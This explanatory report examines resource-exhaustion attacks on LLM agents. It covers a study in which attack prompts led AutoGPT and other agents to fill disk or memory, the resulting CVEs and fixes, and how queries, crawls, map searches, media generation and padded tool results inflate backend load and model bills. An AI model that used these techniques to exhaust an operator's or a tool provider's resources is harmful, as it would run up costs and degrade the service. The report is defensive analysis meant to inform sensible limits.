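The researchers ran each agent with its default settings and the minimum hardware it required. If the developers didn't specify a minimum, the agent got 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space. Many companies use larger machines, which would survive some of the tested attacks. But a larger disk only delays the problem if the agent never deletes its files, and an attacker can often ask for a larger file.

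The test files came from the researchers' own server and included ten of about 30 GB each. An attacker sending such files over the internet might need more time. Operators may also have added quotas or monitoring that the default settings lack.

The tested agents ran on GPT-4.1, which also wrote the attack prompts. The study didn't compare models, and newer ones may be better or worse at recognising an unreasonable request. But the limits are missing from the code around the model, so changing the model wouldn't add them. The method requires source code, so the results don't show how common such flaws are in closed commercial agents.

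### What developers have fixed since

When the paper came out, the 36 vulnerabilities had received 15 CVE numbers: seven for AutoGPT, five for AgentScope and three for SuperAGI. The paper hides some of the digits to protect users. All seven AutoGPT numbers fit records that have since become public. Four of these records cover the looped video, the repeated downloads, the news feed and the 50G of memory. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-32424*, CIRCL's *CVE-2025-32436* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2025-32437 Detail* (2026) describe the other three, where components that handle screenshots, audio and video could fill the disk when a user ran them in a loop.

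The match is likely but not certain, because it relies on the visible digits and the descriptions. The paper also classifies the flaw that seems to be the 50G case as a disk problem, while the public record describes a memory problem.

AutoGPT has fixed all seven, two in version 0.6.32 and five in version 0.6.63. Luo and colleagues report that AutoGPT now limits each download to 100 MB and each task's working directory to 1 GB, and deletes the directory when the task ends. The last two changes address the build-up of files, which a limit on individual downloads would not prevent.

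The other eight are harder to trace. CVELogic's *superagi CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* has no entry that matches the three SuperAGI numbers, and GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Agentscope package* lists no resource-exhaustion flaws in AgentScope. The developers may have fixed these flaws without a public record, or they may still be there.

Fixes to individual AutoGPT components also left similar flaws in place elsewhere. The resource-heavy text templates and the undeleted temporary files both affected versions up to 0.6.51, well after the first fixes in version 0.6.32.

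## What makes a text or location request expensive?

The load from a text or location request depends mostly on how much data the backend has to read, which is rarely clear from the request itself. The same short query can read a few rows of one table or billions of rows of another. For image and video requests, covered in the next section, parameters such as resolution and length are a better guide to the work involved.

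Of the 937 tools that Priya and colleagues labelled by hand, 869 were text tools and only 14 handled locations. Their text category covers any tool that doesn't mainly deal with images, sound, video, locations or human interaction, so it includes databases, web crawlers and cloud administration. The parameters they link to resource abuse include record counts, date ranges, filters, and crawl breadth and depth for text tools, and radius, waypoints and precision for location tools. They don't estimate how fast the load rises with each parameter, but it rises in proportion to some, with the square of others, and even faster with crawl depth.

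### Rows returned and rows read

Suppose an online shop stores 100 million orders in one table, and an agent requests the 20 most recent. If the database has an index (a sorted list that points to the rows) on the order date, it can read the last 20 entries and stop. If the agent requests the 20 largest orders and there is no index on the amount, the database has to read all 100 million rows. Both calls have a limit of 20, but the second reads five million times as many rows as the first.

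A high limit creates extra work because the server must hold and send every record, and the host may pass them all to the model. This work grows roughly in proportion to the number of records. A cap on the limit controls it well but doesn't reduce the number of rows that the database reads and discards.

Date ranges and other filters can reduce the amount of data a database reads, but only if the database is organised to use them. With an index on the customer number, a search for one customer's orders reads only a few rows. A search for orders whose comments contain the word "refund" may have to check every comment in the table, and each further condition of this kind adds work per row.

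When a query limits the number of results, a very specific filter can make the database do more work than a vague one. A database that needs any 20 matches can stop early if matches are common, but if only 19 exist, it has to read to the end of the table.

### A warehouse that bills by data read

BigQuery, Google's data warehouse (a database for analysing very large tables), charges for the data that queries read under its default plan. The price is $6.25 per tebibyte (about 1.1 trillion bytes) after a free first tebibyte each month, according to Google Cloud's *BigQuery pricing*. BigQuery stores each column separately and charges for all the data in the columns a query selects, even if the query limits the number of rows it returns.

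Suppose a table holds 12 TiB of orders spread evenly over ten years. Ignoring the free allowance, these queries could each return 20 rows:

| Query | Data read | Price |
|---|---|---|
| All columns, all dates | 12 TiB | $75.00 |
| Two columns that hold 5% of the data, all dates | 0.6 TiB | $3.75 |
| All columns, one month, in a table partitioned by month | 0.1 TiB | $0.63 |

Partitioning means storing the table in separate blocks, here one for each month, so that BigQuery can skip the blocks a query doesn't need. If the agent leaves out the date filter, the query costs $75 again. Lowering the limit from 20 rows to one doesn't reduce the price.

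Google charges whoever runs the query, even if someone else owns and shared the data. An agent can therefore run up a large bill for an operator that owns no large tables. Cancelling a query partway through may not reduce the bill, because Google may still charge up to the full price. On the default plan, all queries in a project also share about 2,000 slots (virtual processors), so a heavy query can slow down the operator's other work.

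Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits* lists a default limit of 200 TiB of queries per project per day, which would cost $1,250. Individual users have no separate limit by default, though operators can set one.

The warehouse can predict much of a query's cost. Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* describes a validator that estimates, before a query runs, how many bytes it will read. BigQuery can do this because it has the sizes of the tables. A gateway that has only the query's text would have to get the estimate from BigQuery. The section on budgets covers refusing calls based on this estimate.

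### Joins

A join combines rows from two tables, for example to add customers' names to a list of orders. The query normally includes a matching condition, such as the same customer number in both tables. Without one, the database performs a cross join, pairing every row in the first table with every row in the second. Two tables of 100,000 rows each produce 10 billion pairs.

Even when a join makes the processors do vastly more work, the database may still read each table only once, so a price based on data read might barely change.

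### What queries do language models write?

Language models usually write reasonable queries but occasionally write very expensive ones. In *Cost Trade-offs of Reasoning and Non-Reasoning Large Language Models...*, Deochake and Mukhopadhyay (2025) gave six models the same 30 questions about a 230 GB Stack Overflow database and ran all 180 queries on BigQuery. The prompts didn't ask the models to limit their data use. Five models answered every question correctly, and the sixth missed one.

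Each model's median query read between 1.2 and 1.6 GB. The averages differed much more, from 1.8 GB for Claude Opus 4.5 to 6.0 GB for GPT-5.1, because a few queries were huge. GPT-5.1 wrote the largest when asked to list questions from users with a reputation over 100,000. It read 36.6 GB, almost as much as the 37 GB table of questions. The researchers attribute such outliers partly to queries that read unnecessary columns, including the full text of posts. This query cost only about 23 cents, but the same mistake on a table a thousand times larger would cost about $230.

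A query's length had almost no correlation with the amount of data it read (0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Running time was also a poor guide, with a correlation of 0.16, because BigQuery can spread a large scan over many machines and finish it quickly. A gateway therefore can't identify queries that read a lot of data by their length, and a timeout won't reliably stop them.

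The most common fault was a missing partition filter. Eighteen of the questions called for a date filter, and the six models' queries omitted it in 26 of 108 cases. GPT-5.2 never omitted it, while Gemini 3 Pro omitted it half the time.

The processing a query needs can be far out of proportion to the data it reads. One Claude Sonnet 4.5 query that joined four tables used 46,620 slot-seconds, or about 13 hours of work for one virtual processor. The model's other 29 queries averaged 72 slot-seconds. Yet Sonnet 4.5 read less data on average than any other model except Opus 4.5.

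The evidence that some queries read far more data than others is stronger than the evidence that reasoning prevents such queries. Deochake and Mukhopadhyay conclude that models that reason before answering write more efficient queries, because the three in their test read 44.5% less data on average than the other three. Without GPT-5.1, however, the difference falls to about 23%, and the medians of the two groups were close even with it included (1.31 and 1.39 GB). The reasoning models were also their makers' flagship models, which could also explain the difference, and each model answered each question only once.

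Newer models also run up large query bills. In *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), 14 models did analysis tasks in a 941 GB BigQuery warehouse for a simulated food delivery company. Over 9,869 runs, the agents' queries read 986 TiB, which would cost $6,160 at list price, compared with $14,502 for the models. For GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, the warehouse made up 92% of the total cost, which an operator watching only the model bill would have missed.

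These figures reflect a cap of 20 GiB per query, which costs about 12 cents to read. Without the cap, a single query over the whole warehouse would have cost about $5.35. The number of queries was unlimited, and a minority of runs repeatedly made queries that came close to the cap. The most expensive run cost $11.36.

Wrong answers add to the bill because someone has to run the query again. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?* (Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas, 2026) calculates the expected cost of a valid answer as the cost of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. If half the attempts succeed, a valid answer costs twice as much as a single attempt on average. BigQuery doesn't charge for queries that return an error, but it does charge for those that run normally and answer the wrong question. Eizaguirre and colleagues stopped their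 agent after its first executed query, partly because unrestricted loops can lead to high bills.

None of these studies involved an attacker. They show how often ordinary work produces resource-intensive queries. An attacker who steered an agent towards the largest table could presumably trigger even heavier ones.

### Crawl breadth and depth

A web crawler starts at one page and follows its links to others. Breadth is the number of links it follows from each page, and depth is the number of times it repeats this. With breadth b and depth d, the number of pages it fetches after the first is:

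pages = b + b² + … + bᵈ

A breadth of 10 and a depth of 4 give 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 pages. Raising the depth to 5 gives 111,110 pages, and doubling the breadth to 20 at depth 4 gives 168,420.

A service can limit both the depth and the breadth of a crawl and still allow an enormous one. Tavily, which sells web search and crawling tools for agents, accepts a depth of 1 to 5 and a breadth of 1 to 500, with defaults of 1 and 20. The defaults give 20 pages, but if an agent raises only the depth, to 5, the formula gives about 3.4 million. Tavily warns in its documentation that greater depth brings "exponential latency growth". It also has a separate parameter for the total number of links to process, which is a more useful limit because it applies to the whole crawl.

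The formula gives a maximum. Pages on the same site often link to each other, so a crawler that skips pages it has already visited may run out of new ones early. A site with 500 pages can't produce 11,110 fetches if the crawler stays on it and fetches each page once. But some sites, such as a calendar with a link to the next month, generate pages endlessly. The agent usually can't tell in advance which kind of site it has.

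Other crawlers handle the total number of pages differently. AWS's *WebCrawlerLimits* gives a maximum of 25,000 pages, fetched at up to 300 per minute from each host. At that rate, 11,110 pages from one host would take about 37 minutes. If a site exceeds the page limit, the job fails and keeps none of the pages. By default, Spatie's crawler library fetches every page it can find, according to the company's *setting crawl limits*. A large crawl also adds load to the websites' servers, which have to deliver the pages.

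### Radius and density

Increasing a search radius from 1 km to 50 km multiplies the area by 2,500 (50²), from about 3 to 7,854 square kilometres. If places were spread evenly, the number of matches would also rise 2,500-fold.

Places aren't spread evenly. Suppose a city centre has 200 restaurants per square kilometre, but the average within 50 km, including suburbs and farmland, is only two. A search with a 1 km radius matches about 630 restaurants, and one with a 50 km radius matches about 15,700, or 25 times as many. In the countryside the increase can be much larger, because a 1 km circle may contain one restaurant and a 50 km circle may reach a city with thousands. A fixed radius cap therefore allows very different amounts of work in different places.

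### When a huge radius is cheap

A large radius may add almost no work if the server only needs the nearest results. Many databases have a spatial index, which groups nearby places into areas so that the server can skip the distant ones. To find the 20 nearest restaurants, the server starts around the user and works outwards, keeping the closest 20 found so far. It stops when every area it hasn't searched is farther away than the farthest of those 20.

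In the city centre described above, the nearest 20 restaurants lie within about 180 metres, so the server does nearly the same work whether the agent sets a radius of 1 km, 50 km or 500 miles. Rejecting the largest value would not protect the server.

This works only if the server ranks results by distance. If it ranks them by rating, the best restaurant may be at the edge of the circle, so the server may have to compare every match unless the developer has prepared another shortcut. The index can also fail to help when few restaurants match the filter. If the user wants a particular regional dish at 4 a.m., the server may search the whole circle without finding 20 restaurants that serve it. The 500-mile search from the first section could therefore overload one server but not another.

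### Distance matrices, waypoints and precision

A distance matrix gives the travel time or distance from each origin to each destination. Its size is the number of origins times the number of destinations, so 25 of each make 625 pairs. Doubling both lists to 50 only doubles the length of the call but quadruples the number of pairs to 2,500.

A waypoint is a stop along a single route. If the stops have a fixed order, each one adds a leg, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of stops. If the service also has to choose the best order, the number of possible orders grows much faster. Ten stops can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways, and 25 stops in about 1.6 × 10²⁵. Practical route planners use shortcuts instead of trying every order, but optimising the order still takes extra work.

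Precision can mean, for example, the detail of a route line or the spacing of a grid. On a grid, the work grows with the square of the precision. A map of an area 100 km by 100 km has 10,000 cells if each is 1 km wide, but 100 million if each is 10 metres wide. Priya and colleagues list precision as a factor that increases the work a request takes, but they don't measure its effect, so how much it matters in real tools is unclear.

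### What services limit today

Large mapping services publish firm limits on these values. Google's *Nearby Search (New)* caps the radius at 50 km and returns at most 20 places. The radius cap applies whether results are ranked by popularity, which is the default, or by distance. The requested fields determine the price tier. Requesting reviews, for instance, costs more than requesting names and addresses. An agent can therefore raise the bill by requesting every field, without changing the radius.

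Google's *Routes API Usage and Billing* limits a route matrix to 625 origin-destination pairs, or 100 if the request involves public transport or the most detailed traffic setting. Google charges for each pair and allows 3,000 pairs a minute, which is fewer than five full matrices. Because this rate limit applies to pairs rather than calls, an agent can't avoid it by packing more pairs into each call.

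OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, has a more flexible query service called Overpass. Callers write queries in a special language, so the service can't simply cap a radius. According to the Overpass API's user manual, each request instead includes limits on how much time and memory it may use.

| Service | Main limits | What the limit or price is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Google Nearby Search | 50 km radius, 20 results, 50 place types per filter | Fields returned |
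| Google Routes, one route | 25 intermediate waypoints | Requests, with a higher price above 10 waypoints or for optimising their order |
| Google Routes, matrix | 625 pairs, or 100 with some options | Pairs |
| Overpass API | 12 GiB of memory and 262,144 seconds, shared by all running requests | Declared time and memory |
| Google Cloud BigQuery | 200 TiB per project per day by default | Data read |

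Google can set simple caps on its map searches because each search has a fixed form and Google controls the data behind it. BigQuery and Overpass accept almost any query, so they limit the resources a query uses.

### How Overpass uses declared limits

A request that doesn't declare a time or memory limit gets 180 seconds and 512 MiB. The server stops any request that exceeds its limits, and it accepts a new request only if the declared time and memory are each at most half of what the server has left.

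Suppose eight running requests take up 512 MiB each, or 4 GiB of the 12 GiB total. That leaves 8 GiB, so the server accepts a ninth request of up to 4 GiB. If that request takes the full 4 GiB, the next can declare at most 2 GiB. As the server fills up, it therefore turns away large requests first, while small ones can still get through. The server waits up to 15 seconds for space before it refuses a request.

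A separate mechanism gives each user a limited number of slots. A request occupies one slot while it runs and for a cool-down period afterwards, which is longer if the request ran longer or the server is busier.

The declaration sets an upper limit and doesn't have to be a good prediction. According to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Overpass API*, the size of a result is known only when the download is complete. In one of its examples, a short query for an area roughly 20 km across retrieves more than 100 MiB of data.

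The same query can also take much longer on one server than on another. On an OpenStreetMap mailing list, mmd (2017, *Overpass request timeout*) timed a query that another user had called "apparently simple" and found that it took 4.5 minutes on the main server and 23 seconds on a development server. The suggested remedy was to raise the timeout to five minutes. An agent that gets a timeout error may raise its timeout too, and it has no obvious way to tell whether the query is worth the extra load.

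Despite these limits, the wiki calls the main public server "overloaded" and asks people to use alternatives if possible. *Setting up an Overpass API server* (SomeoneElse, 2026), an OpenStreetMap contributor's diary entry, describes overuse of the public servers as a "tragedy of the commons". Neither source blames oversized requests in particular. The user manual's examples of problematic use include sending the same request tens of thousands of times a day and downloading the whole world in small pieces. A limit on individual requests would not prevent either.

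## What makes an image or video request expensive?

The amount of work a backend does for an image or video request depends mainly on the number of pixels and frames, the length of the video, and the operation. A tool may retrieve existing media, convert it to another size or format, or generate it from scratch, and a parameter value that is harmless for one operation can require a great deal of work for another.

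### Retrieving, converting and generating

The restaurant request in the first section was for up to 100 restaurants with pictures of three dishes each, or up to 300 pictures. If the image server already has photos of about half a megabyte each, it sends 150 MB, which takes a second or two on a fast connection. If it has to generate the pictures, each one needs GPU time. Google charges 6.7 cents for an image of about a million pixels from its Nano Banana 2 model, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. At that price, 300 pictures would cost $20.10.

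Generating a video also takes far longer than sending a stored one. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) modelled text-to-video services in *Measured from the feed*. In their model, the average clip lasts about 6.5 seconds, takes up 2.4 MiB of storage and needs about 125 seconds of GPU time to generate. Sending a stored copy takes a fraction of a second.

Priya and colleagues sort tools by operation for this reason. Of their 937 tools, 572 retrieve data, 308 transform it and 57 delete it. But their "transform" group covers both creating and modifying data, so it includes tools that shrink photos and tools that generate them. A single limit for the whole group would either block conversions that need little computing power or allow generation that needs a lot.

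### Small files, large pictures

Image files store pictures in compressed form. To resize or analyse a picture, a program normally has to expand it in memory first, and the space it needs depends on the dimensions:

memory = width × height × bytes per pixel

A picture of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels, at 4 bytes per pixel, takes up 3.6 GB of memory once decoded. If most of it is a single flat colour, the file may be only a few megabytes, so a limit on file size would let it through. A server with 64 GB of memory could hold at most 17 such pictures, before making any resized copies.

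An image file usually contains its width and height near the start, so a server can check them before decompressing the rest. A gateway often can't do this, because the tool call may contain only the image's URL.

Some parameters set the size only indirectly. A tool that enlarges pictures may accept a percentage, and 200% doubles both the width and the height. Once enlarged, a picture that was 1,000 by 1,000 pixels needs 16 MB of memory, while one that was 15,000 by 15,000 needs 3.6 GB. Dots per inch work similarly. At 300 dots per inch, a picture four inches wide is 1,200 pixels across, and a 40-inch poster is 12,000. A limit on the percentage or the dots per inch therefore doesn't limit the work unless the server also checks the final dimensions.

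The server in the experiment by Priya and colleagues returned stored images of only 32 by 32 pixels, or about 3 KB each uncompressed. A request for 1,000 of them involved about 3 MB of image data, whereas 1,000 ordinary photos of half a megabyte each would come to 500 MB. A safe limit for their server could therefore be far too high for a photo library.

### Number, size and quality of generated images

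For generated images, the price rises in direct proportion to the number of images but much more slowly with their size. Google Cloud lists these prices per image:

| Model | About 1 megapixel | About 4 megapixels | About 16 megapixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2.1 | $0.034 | $0.05 | $0.113 |
| Nano Banana 2 | $0.067 | $0.101 | $0.15 |
| Nano Banana Pro | $0.134 | $0.134 | $0.24 |

An image with 16 times as many pixels costs between 1.8 and 3.3 times as much. With Nano Banana 2, an ordinary request for one small image costs 6.7 cents, while an extreme request for 1,000 of the largest images costs $150. The extreme request costs about 2,200 times as much because it produces 1,000 times as many images and each costs about 2.2 times as much.

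The quality setting can affect an image's price more than its size does. OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives a standard price of $30 per million output tokens for its gpt-image-2 model, and a higher quality setting uses more tokens. *GPT Image 2 Pricing*, from Segmind, which resells access to the model, lists April 2026 charges for a 1024 by 768 pixel image of about 1 cent at low quality, 4 cents at medium and 15 cents at high. A limit on pixels would not prevent this 15-fold increase.

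Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little of it in each of many steps. Each step takes computation, so a small model that runs many steps can use more energy than a large one that runs fewer. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, mainly because it ran 50 steps and the larger model ran 28. Users can often set the number of steps.

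### Long videos that already exist

The size of a stored video is its bitrate (the amount of data per second) multiplied by its duration. At 8 megabits per second, a 10-hour video contains 8 × 36,000 = 288,000 megabits, or 36 GB. Sending it would fill a 1-gigabit-per-second connection for almost five minutes.

A tool that returns a link avoids this load until someone opens the link. Putting the file itself in the reply increases the load because MCP carries binary data as base64 text, which is about a third larger than the original, so a 300 MB clip becomes 400 MB of text.

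Converting the video takes more work, because the server has to decode every frame and encode it again. At 30 frames a second, 10 hours of video contain 1.08 million frames, so a server that converts 120 frames a second would need two and a half hours. The server holds only a few frames in memory at once, so it is more likely to run short of processor time or disk space than memory. If the new version has half the bitrate, it adds 18 GB to the original's 36 GB, for a total of 54 GB.

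A request for a short clip can still make the server transfer the whole file. Ten seconds of this video take up only 10 MB, but if the tool downloads the full video before cutting it, the server transfers 36 GB, even though the start and end times in the tool call make the job look small.

The agent's own model may also have to process the video. Chung and colleagues found that models used 1.3 to 15 times as much energy per token with video and text as with text alone. For one small model, the CPU prepared frames too slowly to keep the GPU fully busy, so adding GPUs wouldn't help.

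### Why generated video can grow faster than its length

Many video generators are also diffusion models. They divide a compressed version of the video into tokens, each covering a small area over a few frames, and refine all the tokens together at every step. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, give this formula for Wan 2.1, a widely used open model:

tokens = (1 + frames ÷ 4) × (height ÷ 16) × (width ÷ 16)

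A clip of about five seconds, with 81 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels, has 76,500 tokens. To keep the picture consistent, the model uses attention, a calculation that compares tokens with each other. Full attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons is the square of the number of tokens, or almost six billion here. The model repeats these comparisons in each layer at every step.

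If the width, height and duration all double, the number of tokens rises about 8-fold and the number of comparisons up to 64-fold. The total work rises somewhat less, because other parts of the model handle each token separately, so their work grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. For the smaller version of Wan 2.1, the formulas imply that comparisons make up about 84% of the work on the five-second clip, and that doubling all three dimensions multiplies the total work by about 52. The five-second clip took 410 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, so the larger one would take about six hours.

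Doubling only a video's duration multiplies the work by about 3.5, so one long clip takes more work than two clips of half the length. If a service builds a long video from short clips, its work grows roughly in proportion to duration.

### What the measurements show

Delavande and colleagues tested their formulas on the smaller Wan 2.1 model by changing one value at a time. They raised the resolution from 256 by 256 to 3520 by 1980 pixels, the number of frames from 4 to 100 and the number of steps from 1 to 200. Time and energy grew roughly with the square of the pixel count and the square of the frame count, and in direct proportion to the number of steps. The formulas' average error was at most 14%, and under 2% for steps.

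The wording of the prompt didn't affect the running time, because the software always pads or cuts the prompt to 512 tokens. A gateway therefore can't judge the size of the job from the prompt's length.

The tests used one type of GPU and public code without the optimisations that commercial services use. They also stopped at 100 frames, or under seven seconds of video, so any figure for a much longer single clip is an extrapolation.

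Computation grows more slowly for small clips, where the comparisons between tokens make up less of the work. *Back to Pixels* (2026) reports that when the width and height of a 21-frame clip were doubled, Wan 2.1, which works on compressed video, had four times as many tokens and needed 6.9 times the computation. Purely quadratic growth would have required 16 times. PixVid, which has a different design, needed only 17% more computation for the larger clip because its number of main tokens stayed the same. However, it needed 5.8 times as much computation as Wan 2.1 for the small clip and about the same amount for the large one. An operator therefore can't predict how computation will grow without knowing which model the tool uses.

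The choice of model can matter even more than the parameters. Delavande and colleagues also ran seven models with their default settings. Energy is in watt-hours (Wh), and a 10-watt bulb uses 10 Wh in an hour.

| Model | Default clip | Time on one H100 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 16 frames, 512 × 512 | 0.7 seconds | 0.14 Wh |
| LTX-Video | 121 frames, 704 × 512 | 9.7 seconds | 3.7 Wh |
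| CogVideoX-5B | 49 frames, 720 × 480 | 124 seconds | 25 Wh |
| Wan 2.1, smaller version | 81 frames, 1280 × 720 | 410 seconds | 91 Wh |
| Wan 2.1, larger version | 81 frames, 1280 × 720 | 1,875 seconds | 415 Wh |

Commercial services probably use less energy than unoptimised research code. Coignion and colleagues estimate that they need about 28% as much for the same clip. That figure is based on a single estimate by other researchers, who put an 8-second 720p clip from Seedance 1.5, a commercial model, at 102.1 Wh. Coignion and colleagues put their average clip at 24.4 Wh of GPU energy, or about 100 Wh including idle machines, cooling, training and storage. They also expect longer and sharper clips to use more energy, but they use the formulas from Delavande and colleagues, so their projection doesn't independently confirm the growth law.

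Estimates of how much more energy a video takes than an image depend heavily on what researchers compare. Delavande and colleagues put the energy for a short Wan clip at about 30 times that of an average image. Chung and colleagues tested both kinds of model on the same hardware and found that videos took one to two orders of magnitude more energy than images, at 7 to 322 Wh per video. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of earlier studies, cites 1,141 joules for an image and 3.4 million joules for a five-second video. It gives the difference as about 700-fold, but the two figures imply nearly 3,000-fold. The comparison by Chung and colleagues is the most useful for planning because it used one method throughout.

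### What video providers charge

Google Cloud charges for most generated video by the second. These are its list prices:

| Model | 720p | 1080p | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 with sound | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| Veo 3.1 without sound | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast with sound | $0.10 | $0.12 | $0.30 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite with sound | $0.05 | $0.08 | Not listed |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash with sound | About $0.07 | About $0.10 | About $0.21 |

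(Google prices Omni by the token, so the last row converts its token rates into dollars per second.)

An 8-second clip from Veo 3.1 at 720p with sound costs 8 × $0.40 = $3.20. An hour at 4K costs 3,600 × $0.60 = $2,160, or 675 times as much. A single clip usually lasts a few seconds, so a tool that accepted a request for an hour of video would have to order 450 clips of 8 seconds and join them. If the video service limited clip length, that would not stop the request, because each clip would be within the limit.

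An operator with its own GPUs would lose capacity instead. Coignion and colleagues estimate that the 8-second Seedance clip takes about 525 seconds on one H100. At that rate, 450 clips, even at 720p, would take about 66 GPU-hours and occupy eight H100s for more than eight hours.

Prices are only a rough guide to computing load. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame, but Veo 3.1 with sound costs only 1.5 times as much at 4K. One possible reason is that Google generates the video at 720p and then enlarges it, so the compute-heavy attention step would never have to process all the extra pixels. This would fit Omni's pricing, in which the 4K rate of 17,376 tokens per second exactly equals the 720p rate plus the rate for enlarging 720p video to 4K.

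OpenAI's prices followed the number of pixels more closely. *Sora 2 Pro* lists $0.30 a second at 720p and $0.70 at 1080p, which has 2.25 times as many pixels. OpenAI discontinued the Sora API on 24 September 2026, according to Magic Hour's *Sora 2 pricing*.

Price cuts also let a fixed dollar limit allow more video. Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut* reports that Google cut the price of Veo 3 with sound from $0.75 to $0.40 a second. A $100 limit that had allowed 133 seconds of video would then have allowed 250. A dollar limit controls spending, but an operator who also wants to protect GPUs or disk space needs a limit in seconds.

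People can misread the price of a video before they request it. In a post on Google's developer forum, *The documentation for Veo 3.1 using table is incostient*, a user points out that one Google page listed $0.40 per video while the documentation listed $0.40 per second. An agent that relied on the per-video price would expect an 8-second clip to cost $0.40 instead of $3.20.

### Why long jobs are hard to recall

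Video generation often runs as a background job, which continues after the connection closes. To stop it, someone has to notice the mistake, find the job's identifier and send a separate cancellation request. A single clip may be finished by then, since clips take only about two minutes of GPU time on average.

Cancelling early is much more useful for a large batch. If eight GPUs work on the hour-long video and each clip takes 525 seconds, they finish about nine of the 450 clips in the first ten minutes. Cancelling then avoids 98% of the work, if the tool also cancels every clip still waiting.

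A generation job can technically be stopped quickly. *GENSERVE* (2026), which describes a system for generating images and videos on shared GPUs, reports that one step of a 720p video took 781 milliseconds. The system could pause a job between steps, and the pause itself took at most 4.2 microseconds. A service could cancel jobs at the same points, but its developers would have to build that in.

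Cancelling a job, even quickly, saves only the work that remains. A diffusion model refines all the frames of a clip together, so a half-finished job contains no finished seconds of video the user can keep. A half-finished download of a ten-hour video, by contrast, may contain five usable hours.

Billing rules offer limited protection. Google Cloud charges only for requests that succeed, but a finished video job counts as a success even if nobody wants the video any more. Google made an exception for long text in November 2026. If a Gemini 4 model writes more than 32,000 tokens, Google charges for the tokens the customer can retrieve, even if the request fails because the client stopped waiting.

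### Audio

Audio follows the same rules as video but usually involves much less data. The uncompressed size is the sampling rate (measurements per second) multiplied by the bytes per sample, the number of channels and the duration in seconds. Ten hours of CD-quality stereo take up 44,100 × 2 × 2 × 36,000 bytes, or about 6.4 GB, though compressed files are much smaller.

Audio is also cheaper than video. Google Cloud charges about half a cent per minute to transcribe recordings with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, so ten hours cost about $3, although the model accepts at most one hour per file. Google's Lyria 3 model generates a 30-second music clip for 4 cents. Generating ten hours of 720p video with sound on Veo 3.1 would cost $14,400.

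### Text, location, image and video compared

When an operator adds a video tool to an agent that has search tools, each video call can cost far more than a search. Google Cloud charges 1.4 cents for each search or map query that a Gemini 4 model makes beyond a free monthly allowance, and one 8-second Veo clip costs about as much as 229 of those queries.

Different kinds of tool also need limits in different units. Priya and colleagues suggest counting records for text retrieval and seconds for video, and the table extends this idea to all four kinds. Its entries for which resource runs out first are inferences from how the tools work, because none of the studies cited here compared all four on the same system.

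| | Text | Location | Image | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main cost driver** | Data read or pages fetched | Places compared or pairs of points | Pixels and number of images, plus quality if generated | Duration and bitrate if retrieved; frames, resolution and steps if generated |
| **How the work grows** | In proportion to data read, but exponentially with crawl depth | With the square of the radius if places are evenly spread; origins × destinations for a matrix | In proportion to number × width × height for conversion; price rises more slowly with size for generation | In proportion to duration if retrieved or joined from clips; up to the square of the tokens for a single generated clip |
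| **Resource likely to run out first** | Database workers or query budget | Database processors or the provider's quota | Memory for conversion; money or GPU time for generation | Network or disk for retrieval; processors for conversion; money or GPU time for generation |
| **When the cost becomes visible** | Often only during the query, unless the database can estimate it | Before the call for pairs; during the search for a radius | Before expanding the file, if the server checks its dimensions; before generation, from the price list | Once the server knows the length and bitrate; before generation, from the seconds requested |
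| **Natural unit for a limit** | Bytes read or total pages | Pairs, or places examined | Total pixels, or images at a given quality | Seconds at a given resolution, or total bytes |

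## Can many modest calls do the same damage?

A long series of ordinary tool calls can do as much damage as one oversized call, but it mainly raises the agent operator's model bill, whereas an oversized call mainly burdens the tool's backend. The bill rises because the host resends the growing conversation history to the model at every step.

### How resending the history raises the bill

Model providers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. The first time the host calls the model, it sends a prompt of P tokens with the instructions, the tool definitions and the user's request. If the model calls a tool and the result is T tokens long, the second prompt has P + T tokens. After another result of the same length, the third has P + 2T, and the Nth has P + (N − 1)T. Adding up all N prompts gives:

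total input = N × P + (N(N − 1) ÷ 2) × T

With a first prompt of 2,000 tokens and results of 1,000 tokens each, the totals are:

| Model calls | First prompt, sent each time | Tool results, sent repeatedly | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 1,225,000 | 1,325,000 |

Ten times as many calls use 66 times as many tokens, even though no result is longer than about 750 words. At an illustrative price of $2 per million input tokens, the cost rises from 4 cents to $2.65.

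Zhang and colleagues, who give this formula, point out that harmless sessions grow the same way, because an agent needs its earlier results to continue a task. The formula leaves out the text the model writes, which the host usually also adds to the history, so real totals are somewhat higher.

An attacker gains more by adding calls than by lengthening results. In the 50-call session, doubling the length of every result multiplies the total by 1.9, while doubling the number of calls multiplies it by 3.9.

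Many providers slow this growth by charging less for input they have recently processed and cached. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 50-call session would cost about 36 cents instead of $2.65. Some hosts also shorten the history when it approaches the limit of the model's context window. From then on, the provider bills each call for at most one full window of input, so the total cost grows in proportion to the number of calls rather than its square.

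Zhang and colleagues checked that padding in a tool result returns in later prompts. In eight sessions, an agent using a model labelled gpt-5.5 fetched three pages of a document. When the tool added 400 tokens of padding to only the first result, each of the next three prompts was about 405 tokens longer than in a normal session. When it padded every result, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens, though this was measured in a single session. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions.

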